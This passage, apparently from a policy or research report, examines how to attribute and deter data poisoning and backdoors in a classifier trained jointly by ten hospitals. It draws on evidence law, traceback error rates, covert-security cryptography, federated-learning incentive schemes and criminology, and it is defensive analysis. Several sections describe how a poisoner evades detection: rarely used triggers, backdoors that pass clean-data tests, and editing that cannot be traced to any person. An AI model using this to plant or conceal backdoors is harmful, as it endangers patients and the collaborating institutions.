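Even if everyone accepts the 91% figure, they may not accept it as proof. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about purely statistical evidence.

L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers have no ticket records or witnesses, and they sue a spectator chosen at random. There is a 50.1% chance that this spectator sneaked in, so it is more likely than not. But the organisers could win against all 1,000 with the same argument, including the 499 who paid.

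In the blue bus hypothetical, a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and one company owns 80% of the blue buses in town. Most people are reluctant to hold the company liable on that figure alone. The hypothetical is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which Massachusetts' highest court ruled against an injured driver even though the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street.

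People who would accept statistics as proof argue that all evidence is probabilistic. A witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time is as likely to be wrong as an inference from an 80% market share, so a court that accepts the witness and rejects the market share treats equally reliable evidence differently. They also argue that courts will make more mistakes overall if they refuse good statistics. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended much of this reasoning.

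Opponents try to explain what the witness adds. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual should be causally connected to what that individual did. The witness saw a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but the accident had no effect on the company's market share. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher similarly argued in 2012 that good evidence would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. The attendance figures would have been the same if the randomly chosen spectator had paid. Martin Smith has argued that false testimony needs an explanation, such as poor light or a lie, whereas no explanation is needed if the spectator is one of the 499 who had paid.

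A high responsibility score can result from something a contributor did or only from whose data it holds. If hospital four planted marked scans, the scans caused its high score, and with honest data it would probably have had a low one. The score then passes the tests of Thomson and of Enoch and colleagues, and is more like a DNA match than a market share. But if hospital nine's score is high because its patients resemble the patient in the incident, the score doesn't reflect anything the hospital's staff did, and the hospital is in the position of the spectator at the rodeo. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart, which seems the best reason not to find a contributor guilty by score alone. Smith's test also counts against the score, because a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate leads, by design, to accusing one innocent hospital in a thousand, and such an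 accusation needs no special explanation.

David Kaye argued in 1979 that if a plaintiff offers only a statistic when better evidence should be available, the absence of that evidence is a reason for doubt. With the scans in escrow, the hospitals could retrain the model overnight without hospital four's data. An accuser who offers only a score should have to explain why there was no retraining run.

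### Expert evidence in American courts

No court seems to have ruled on who poisoned a jointly trained model, so the rules on expert evidence are the best guide. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions, as Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* explains. The testimony must help the court and rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case. The judge uses this standard to decide whether the jury may hear the expert. The jury separately decides whether the accused contributor is liable.

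Judges also consider the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which Rumberger's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* lists as testing, peer review, the potential error rate, standards controlling the method's operation and acceptance among scientists. Traceback does reasonably well on the first two, since researchers have tested it on many attacks and FLForensics appeared at a leading conference. Its error rate is known for photos in a laboratory but not for the ten hospitals. No standard fixes the number of checkpoints, the threshold or the number of top records to average, so an expert could choose these settings after seeing which hospital they implicate. Scientists do not yet agree on which method to use.

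Experts may also overstate the evidence. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic science for the US president's advisers, asked the rule-makers for standards that would keep forensic testimony valid and "not overstated". An expert would be overstating the evidence by telling jurors that, because UTrace is 99.8% accurate, hospital four is 99.8% likely to be responsible.

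Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but it is less clear whether it applies when a hospital manager tells the court that the program identified hospital four. Federal rule-makers published proposed Rule 707 in 2025 to close that gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) explains that the rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the expert standards when no expert presents it, and objects that judges would have to become experts on training data. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department also opposed the rule, arguing that existing rules were enough. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

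In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and kept a revised draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes treating an AI system's statements to a witness as hearsay, as if a person had made them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because it relies on cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

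The revised draft is still useful to anyone writing a consortium contract. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, and the opposing party would have to receive notice. The accompanying note suggests that judges check several things:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
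- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing party has access to the system and enough information about how it works

UTrace would struggle with the second check in a dispute among hospitals. The escrow should help a good deal with the third.

### A European comparison

European courts generally have fewer rules than American courts about which evidence to admit, and leave more to the judge. Germany's code of civil procedure lets judges weigh the evidence freely, and they often appoint the expert themselves. But showing that a claim is 51% likely to be true may not be enough. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice required a degree of certainty that silences doubt without excluding it completely. A German judge might therefore be more willing than an American judge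 to consider hospital four's score, but still find it insufficient.

English civil courts decide cases on the balance of probabilities, and experts owe their first duty to the court. In *R v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal objected to asking a criminal jury to apply Bayes' theorem to DNA evidence because it thought the method needlessly complicated. An expert who presents the 91% calculation might face the same objection, although an arbiter who understands the calculation could use it.

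In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts accept serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence of causation where medical research was inconclusive, but it did not let them treat a fixed set of facts as automatic proof. By that reasoning, a rule that any attribution score above a threshold proves causation would look suspect.

Patients may find it easier than hospitals to prove a claim. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A misdiagnosed patient could therefore win against the classifier's makers without knowing which hospital was responsible, and the makers would then need to trace the defect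 to that hospital to recover the money.

Outside Europe, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

### Incidents staged to frame a contributor

Receipts like Arc's stop a clinic from inventing a prediction, but a clinic can still frame a hospital by collecting real errors and reporting only those that implicate it. If each ordinary error has a 0.1% chance of implicating hospital nine, a clinic that reports 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of producing at least one accusation. A clinic that had built an imitation of the classifier could search privately for errors likely to implicate the hospital and report only a few.

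The best protection is to prevent whoever reports errors from choosing which ones are investigated. The arbiter could pick incidents at random from all confirmed errors, require that the same pattern appear at a second, unrelated clinic, and count every error submitted, including those whose investigation found nothing. The contract could also make a clinic pay for an investigation it started in bad faith.

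Fabricated evidence can go undetected long enough to support an indictment. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas where prosecutors obtained an indictment using audiovisual material that a confidential informant had fabricated. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination detected the fabrication, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

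A hospital may also claim that the scans held against it are fakes. The federal committee has a working draft of a rule, 901(c), on evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. The challenger would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. This seems fair for the hospitals too, because hospital four couldn't halt every investigation just by calling the scans fake. Brinsa reports a proposed list of warning signs that includes missing metadata, gaps in custody and the absence of the original file. Some of these can be settled from the escrow, but others only from the hospital's scanner files.

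### Letting the accused test the method

An accused hospital's own expert should get the program's source code, settings and calibration data as well as the report, and should be able to run approved tests in the enclave. Useful tests include repeating the training with different random starting values and replacing hospital four's scans with another hospital's. The expert could also submit ordinary errors to see how often the program attributes them to hospital four.

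The consortium can measure the tracing method's error rates on its own data before any incident. The enclave plants a harmless test backdoor in one randomly chosen hospital's scans, trains a copy of the classifier, and checks which hospitals the tracing program flags. Each run tests the program on one guilty hospital and nine innocent ones. Twenty overnight runs would give 180 tests of innocent hospitals, and if none were flagged, the false positive rate would probably be below about 1.7%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 333 runs, or 11 months. Even a small test would be better evidence about these ten hospitals than an error rate measured on photos of animals and vehicles, provided the attackers' poison isn't already distorting the results.

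A second team could analyze the same sealed evidence with its own program and a different method, without knowing the first team's answer. If the teams agreed, the result would be unlikely to come from a software bug or a convenient choice of settings. But they couldn't multiply two 0.1% error rates to get one in a million, because both methods could make the same mistake about a hospital with unusual patients.

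Sometimes the parties dispute whether certain records were in the training data, perhaps because the enclave's logs were lost. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects a company of training a model on its stolen records. Sharma argues that membership inference gives the bank "a score, not a proof", and that no one can bound its false positive rate without a reference model trained without the record. Lacking such a model, the bank doesn't know what score the record would get if the company had never used it. A high score might only mean that the record is easy to predict.

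That argument is strong against an outsider who has only the finished model, but weaker in the consortium, where the escrow holds all the training data and the enclave can train the reference models. Secret responses chosen at random, like those in *Winter Soldier*, also avoid the problem, because anyone can calculate how often a model would produce them by chance. But someone has to plant them before training, and Sharma warns that a dishonest trainer may remove such markers.

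Even with the escrow, investigators can't build a perfect reference model for hospital four if its original files are gone, because leaving out its data isn't the same as training on the clean scans it would otherwise have sent.

Sharma's alternative is a cryptographic protocol that proves which training records came from the bank's committed dataset. In tests, it identified every such record and wrongly certified none. But it works only for linear and logistic regression, and it takes about three seconds to prove each training step. It also assumes, but does not enforce, that two sets of commitments describe the same data. For the hospitals, it would prove whose records went into the model but not whether those records caused the error.

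The GDPR is less of an obstacle to using the bank's records in court than Sharma suggests. Sharma argues that the bank can't show them to a court without risking a breach, because the law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. But in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court deciding whether to order the disclosure of such data must weigh the affected people's interests and limit the disclosure to what is necessary. A judge could therefore order hospital four to produce 20 scans without names.

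### Arbitration and consortium contracts

The hospitals can have arbitrators settle these questions instead of a judge. Many countries base their arbitration law on a United Nations model that lets arbitrators decide which evidence to admit and how much weight to give it, unless the parties have agreed their own procedure. The hearing can be private, which matters when the evidence is medical scans. More than 170 countries have joined the convention that lets a winner enforce an award abroad. However, a court can set an award aside if one side had no proper chance to present its case. Hospital four could challenge an award on that ground if the contract made the program's output final and gave the hospital no way to contest it.

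A contract can also avoid the question of guilt. It could exclude a contributor from the next run solely because its score, calculated with a named version of the program, is above 0.38. Hospital four would then not have to admit anything, and the others would have to prove only that the score was calculated correctly. Requiring a large payment on the same basis would be much harsher and might not be enforceable. English courts, for example, refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

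A contract between the hospitals binds only those that signed it, so an injured patient can still sue in an ordinary court and a prosecutor can still bring charges.

### Matching the evidence to the consequence

How much evidence to require depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Let c be the harm of acting against an innocent hospital and m the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. Acting is better on average when the probability of guilt exceeds

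c / (c + m)

If missing one training run does an honest hospital 1 unit of harm, and keeping a poisoner in the project does 20, the threshold for suspension is a 1/21 probability of guilt, or about 5%, so even the 29% from unlearning would justify it. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual civil standard. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

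UTrace's 91% is the probability that hospital four's data contain the poison. That reaches Blackstone's figure, but if a break-in is as likely as sabotage, the probability that the hospital's own staff planted the poison is only about 45%.

| Consequence | Standard | Evidence to require | What can remain unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting out one training run | Well below 50% | A confirmed incident and a score above the agreed threshold | Whether the hospital's data caused the error |
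| Permanent exclusion of the suspect data | More likely than not | Repeated retraining runs without the data that remove the error, confirmed by a second team | Who altered the data, and why |
| Expulsion of the hospital | Well above 50% | The same, plus evidence of sabotage or of a serious failure it refuses to correct | Which employee was responsible |
| Compensation | More likely than not | The same causal evidence, proof of loss, and a breach of duty such as careless labelling or weak security | Whether anyone acted deliberately |
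| Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | All the causal evidence, plus logs, messages or witnesses that connect a person to the poison and show intent | Nothing the offence requires |

Compensation needs less evidence of intent than expulsion because a careless hospital may owe money for damage it didn't intend. The contract could also make each hospital pay for harm its data cause even if the hospital did nothing wrong, and hospitals could insure against that. Hospital five's insurer would then pay for the harm caused by its old machine, and the hospital would stay in the project.

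Prosecution is hardest because the offence usually depends on a state of mind. The part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act closest to this case covers someone who knowingly sends information to a computer and intentionally damages it without authorisation. Prosecutors would first have to persuade a court that this covers sending mislabelled scans to a project that had invited the hospital's data, and then show that a particular person knew what the marks would do. Even with a hundred marked scans from hospital four, a responsibility score far above the threshold and a retraining run that confirms it, a careful saboteur could avoid charges because nobody can show who edited the files.

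## Whether the threat of being identified deters poisoning

The threat of charges is unlikely to deter a saboteur who expects to avoid them. Shan and colleagues argue, however, that the risk of being caught "acts as a strong deterrent", partly because an attacker can try repeatedly to beat a defence, while a traceback has to succeed only once. They give no evidence of this effect, and their experiments tested only the tracing.

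Deterrence means that someone who could poison the data decides not to because they fear the consequences. Prevention works even if the attacker isn't afraid. A filter can remove the poison, for example, and expelling a culprit stops its next attempt. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin similarly separates the effect of the threat of prison from the effect of keeping offenders locked up. A tracing system may also reassure honest hospitals enough that they join the project. It could do that without deterring anyone, if honest hospitals trusted it and saboteurs knew how to evade it.

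### How large the penalty has to be

The usual starting point is the economic model of crime by Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. It assumes that people offend when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. Write Y for the gain from an offence, f for the punishment in money, p for the probability of punishment and U for how much the offender values a sum of money. Then

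value of offending = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

An offender who cares only about the average sum, and would otherwise gain nothing, expects Y − pf. The threat deters this offender if

pf > Y, and so f > Y/p

A poisoner is penalized only if someone discovers the backdoor, the investigation attributes it to the right contributor, and the project enforces the penalty, so p is the product of these three probabilities. UTrace caught 24% of culprits when four contributors shared the poison in the Subpopulation attack. If attribution succeeds at that rate, and discovery and enforcement each have a 50% chance, then p = 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the penalty must exceed about 17 times the gain to deter poisoning.

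| Discovery | Attribution | Enforcement | Overall probability | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 50% | 6% | 17 times the gain |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 50% | 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 24% | 50% | 11% | 9 times |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 90% | 81% | 1.2 times |

Better tracing alone can't bring the figure below four. To lower it further, the hospitals would have to notice more backdoors or punish more of the culprits they identify.

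A poisoner who controls all four accounts has more than a 24% chance of being caught, since one accusation may expose the whole scheme. If accusations were independent, UTrace would catch at least one account 67% of the time (1 − 0.76⁴), and the penalty would have to exceed only six times the gain.

A traceback has to succeed only once to catch a repeat attacker, but this deters less than it seems to because the attacker can also gain from each attempt. If each attempt carries a 6% chance of punishment, an attacker who continues until punished makes about 17 attempts on average (1/0.06). To deter them, the penalty still has to exceed about 17 times the gain from one attempt.

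Becker points out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a society can save money by catching very few of them and punishing them severely. A consortium can do this only to a limited extent. If poisoning is worth $100,000, a penalty of 17 times the gain is $1.7 million, which some hospitals couldn't pay and a court might refuse to enforce.

### How often to audit

Traceback begins only after an incident, but the hospitals could also audit one another at random. An auditor might visit a hospital and compare some of its submitted scans with the scanner's original files. If 100 of a hospital's 5,000 scans carry a planted mark, a random sample of 50 includes at least one 64% of the time, and a sample of 150 does 95% of the time. If only five carry the mark, a sample of 150 would include at least one about 14% of the time.

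Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. If the inspector never inspects, the citizen gains by offending, but if the inspector always inspects, the citizen doesn't offend and the inspections waste money. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

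For the hospitals, let G be the gain from undetected poison, F the penalty, K the cost of an audit and R the benefit to the project of catching a poisoner. Audits can miss things, so let λ be the chance that an audit finds the poison, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) does in its general version of the game. A hospital is indifferent when G equals the audit rate times λF, and the project is indifferent when K equals the poisoning rate times λR:

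audit rate = G/(λF)

poisoning rate = K/(λR)

Suppose G is $100,000, K is $20,000 and R is $500,000.

| Penalty | Chance that an audit finds the poison | Audit rate | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| $2 million | 100% | 5% | 4% |
| $1 million | 64% | 16% | 6% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and leaves the amount of poisoning unchanged, which is the paradox in the title of Ishikawa and Fontanari's paper. The project responds to a higher penalty by auditing less, until poisoning is as attractive as before. Only cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding audits reduce poisoning.

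Ishikawa and Fontanari tried to escape the paradox by simulating finite populations whose members copy anyone doing better than they are. High penalties suppressed crime, and so did penalties barely larger than the gain from it, while intermediate penalties carried the most risk. But when inspectors were very rare, the size of the penalty again made no difference. Because people in the model only copy one another, crime can never return once the last criminal has reformed. The model is therefore not a close match for ten hospitals that make their own plans.

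The project would do better to commit to audits in advance. Poisoning persists in equilibrium because an auditor who expects honesty is tempted to skip the audit. The hospitals could remove that temptation by paying for a year of audits beforehand and letting the enclave draw the names. With a $1 million penalty and a 64% chance of finding the poison, any announced audit rate above 16% would make honesty the better choice for a hospital that reasons this way. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this kind of advance commitment "leadership" in *Inspection games*.

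Commitment works less well with a fixed number of audits, because the hospitals can count them. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector who commits to the right random schedule deters violations only while inspections remain. With two audits for 12 training runs, the formula sets the chance of auditing the first run at 15% if the penalty equals the gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance falls to 7%, since the auditor can hold more in reserve. In that model, an inspection reveals only a violation in progress. The hospitals' escrow also lets an auditor examine scans from earlier runs, so a hospital that poisons the data after the last audit of the year could still be caught the following year.

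### Covert security

Cryptographers have built a similar threat into secure multi-party computation (MPC). *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed a middle course between protocols that are secure only if everyone follows the rules and protocols that withstand any cheating. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but the protocol ensures that honest parties catch any attempt with at least a fixed probability ε, called the deterrence factor.

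In a simple version with two parties, the check works like this:

1. The party that might cheat prepares several copies of its part of the computation, each from its own random starting number, and commits to all of them.
2. The other party picks one copy at random to use and asks for the starting numbers of the rest.
3. It recomputes those copies. A mismatch reveals the cheating.

If there are n copies, a cheater who corrupts one of them escapes only if the other party happens to choose that copy. The probability of detection is therefore ε = 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two copies and 90% for ten. If every detected cheat is punished, Becker's condition requires a penalty of more than 2 times the gain with two copies, or about 1.1 times with ten. This approach is faster than protocols that must stop nearly every attempt, which do much more work.

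Detection doesn't guarantee punishment, though. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in the original covert model, the honest party can't prove the cheating to anyone else. In *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi added public verifiability, which lets the honest party give evidence that any outsider can check. They believe that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences "vastly exceeds" the ordinary deterrent, so even a small ε would be enough. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) points out that both versions suit parties with known identities and reputations to protect, and proposes adding a financial penalty. The ten hospitals have known identities and reputations.

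However, covert security, like other forms of MPC, takes the contributors' data as given, so it doesn't cover poisoned scans. Cryptographers define a protocol as secure by comparing it with an imaginary one in which every party gives its input to a trusted helper that computes the result. A party could give that helper any input, so entering marked scans doesn't count as cheating, whatever the value of ε. Covert security would catch a server operator who falsified the training. It could also catch a hospital that swapped its data after committing to them, if the protocol checks the commitment.

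*TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021) uses trusted hardware to test a random selection of each worker's computations, and models the testing as a game. A worker who fakes computations saves some effort but risks losing the benefit of staying in the system. The saving is small in practice, so this risk is a credible deterrent to laziness. It has the same limit against sabotage, because a saboteur can do every computation correctly on bad data and pass the tests.

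### Deposits and payments in federated learning

Several designs for federated learning use financial incentives to encourage good behaviour. *SettleFL* (2026) takes deposits and confiscates them from anyone who posts an incorrect commitment or challenges a correct one. Its proof that honesty is an equilibrium compares an honest payoff, which includes a bonus, with a cheating payoff, which includes losing the deposit. The proof assumes that any cheating triggers a dispute that the cheater loses, so neither payoff includes a probability of detection. This assumption is reasonable for incorrect commitments, which a computer can check, but a contributor can post a correct commitment to poisoned data and keep the deposit.

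*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) has clients stake tokens and vote. Clients that vote against the majority lose tokens and eventually have to leave. The proof shows that dishonest voters lose money as long as they are a minority. It doesn't show that honest voters can recognise a backdoor, and if they can't, they will vote for it.

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying clients only for updates that pass a test. Taking part costs each client 2 units. The server tests each client's updated model on 200 clean examples, and if the loss is below a threshold, it uses the update and pays the client 10 units. Otherwise the client earns nothing and is 2 units worse off. When half of 100 clients mislabelled handwritten digits, the final model was 96.7% accurate,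 compared with 43.5% under ordinary averaging.

The paper concludes that poisoning becomes economically irrational, but its theorem requires the attack to raise the loss on clean data significantly. A backdoored model can do well on clean data, in which case its sender would earn the same 8 units as an honest client, plus whatever the backdoor is worth. The formula also leaves out any gain from the attack itself, so it describes an attacker motivated only by the server's payments. In the tests, the attackers were programs that went on mislabelling digits however much they lost. The tests therefore show that the filter works, but not whether losing money would deter an attacker. The filter's threshold of 2.5 is also loose, because with the usual loss, a model that gives all ten answers equal probability scores about 2.3 and would earn the reward.

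### Attackers the penalty doesn't reach

Becker's condition assumes an offender who fears the penalty, but several kinds of poisoner have reason not to.

An attacker can lower the chance of discovery by using the trigger rarely. A backdoor that nobody triggers will probably never be discovered. Suppose clinics have a 5% chance of noticing each use, the traceback is perfect, and the project enforces the penalty half the time. An attacker who continues until someone notices uses the trigger about 20 times on average, so the penalty has to exceed 40 times the value of one use to deter them. A buyer who needs one important scan misread may use it once and face a 2.5% chance of punishment.

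If an intruder poisons the data through hospital four's account, hospital four loses its deposit, so the penalty doesn't deter the intruder. It may still help by giving hospitals a reason to protect their passwords. *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) models this kind of attacker, who chooses which clients to attack while the server chooses which to admit. Excluding clients makes the model worse, so the server can't do it all the time. An attacker who wants to harm the project or a particular hospital might even welcome the exclusion, and a heavier penalty would then make the attack more attractive.

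Similarly, a hospital clerk who takes a bribe to plant marked scans may lose their job, while the hospital pays the $1.7 million.

Members who are about to leave have little to lose from expulsion. The project can hold deposits for, say, two years after training, but large deposits are expensive. With a gain of $100,000 from poisoning and the 6% chance of punishment, each of the ten hospitals would have to deposit about $1.7 million, which costs about $85,000 a year at 5% interest. With nearly perfect attribution, each would have to deposit $400,000, which costs $20,000 a year.

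### Honest members who leave

Innocent hospitals also face some risk of a penalty, which weakens deterrence. If an honest hospital has a 2% chance of wrongful punishment and a poisoner has a 6% chance of punishment, poisoning adds only four percentage points to the risk. To deter poisoning, the penalty must then exceed 25 times the gain, instead of about 17 times if honest hospitals were never punished.

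Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, give a general version of this calculation. They study clients that improve a project's performance scores while making the model worse, a different offence from planting a hidden backdoor, and find the lowest penalty that makes this unprofitable:

lowest penalty = (gain from cheating − gain from honesty) / (cheater's risk of a penalty − honest client's risk)

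If cheating and honesty carry the same risk of being penalized, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. Penalties above an upper limit also discourage useful cooperation among clients. Kim and colleagues state that the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating never exceeds this limit, so some penalty always meets both requirements. Their proof doesn't establish this, since it allows the range between the minimum and the upper limit to be empty.

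The same thing could happen to the hospitals. Suppose the project is worth $100,000 to a cancer centre whose unusual patients give it a 10% chance of wrongful punishment. The centre should leave if the penalty exceeds $1 million. Deterring a poisoner with the same gain and a 6% chance of punishment takes a penalty of about $1.7 million, so any penalty large enough to deter the poisoner would also drive out the centre.

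*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) found a milder version of this problem in its own scheme, which charges companies for contributions that differ from everyone else's. The charges average out to zero, but an honest company with unusual data may have to pay a lot. The paper warns that such companies might stay away even though the model needs their data. It recommends keeping the charges as low as possible and using the scheme only where the companies' data are plausibly similar.

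### What deters other offenders

Criminologists have much more evidence about deterrence than computer scientists do. Nagin's review concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised trial, the threat of a short but near-certain jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. In contrast, longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and teenagers in Florida offended about as often just after they became liable to adult punishment as just before.

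*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), reaches the same conclusion, but it draws on Nagin's earlier work, so it adds little independent support. A 2024 paper from the US research firm NSI also ranks certainty first, then speed, then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have seldom measured. If speed does matter, traceback is a weaker deterrent, because clinics may not notice a backdoor until years after training.

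In Becker's formula, an offender who is indifferent to risk responds equally to a 10% rise in the probability of punishment and a 10% rise in its severity. Becker infers that offenders who respond more to the probability must enjoy risk. If the same is true of poisoners, they will accept worse average odds, and a penalty of 17 times the gain won't be enough to deter them. This favours spending on better detection and tracing before raising the penalty, and it suits the mild, predictable remedy of suspending a contributor from one training run.

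Nagin also distinguishes between police standing guard, which discourages people from committing crimes, and police catching offenders afterwards. The evidence for deterrence is strong for standing guard and limited for catching offenders. When police doubled their patrols at the worst locations in one experiment, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. After the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. Traceback catches offenders afterwards, and poisoning is closer to fraud than to robbery. By this analogy, visible checks on incoming data may deter poisoning more than tracing after an incident.

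The analogy is limited because most of these studies concern individuals and street crime, while a poisoner may be a hospital, a company or an intelligence service. Nagin notes that losing the respect of friends and family, or a place in society, may be far worse for an offender than the legal penalty. An organisation that depends on public trust may be especially sensitive to exposure. An announcement that a hospital had poisoned a medical classifier might harm it more than any fine, but the harm would be the same if the announcement were false.

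For state attackers, a closer comparison is governments publicly accusing one another of hacking. In 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures, and later imposed sanctions and charged a North Korean programmer. In 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Public accusations didn't stop North Korean hacking, although nobody knows how much there would have been without the accusations.

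China's case looks more encouraging. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and the two countries agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets online. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen. But the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and China was reorganising its military at the time. Governments could threaten China with trade sanctions, which a consortium of hospitals can't do.

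The most useful evidence on joint training would be how the other members of a project behaved after one was caught and punished. None of the real poisoning cases that NIST lists was a joint project, so they can't provide this evidence.

To test the idea on a small scale, researchers could pay volunteers to contribute data to a shared model, offer some of them a private bonus for planting a backdoor, and randomly vary the chance of being traced and the fine for those caught. If doubling the chance of being traced reduced poisoning more than doubling the fine did, the findings on crime would probably carry over, at least to volunteers with small sums at stake.
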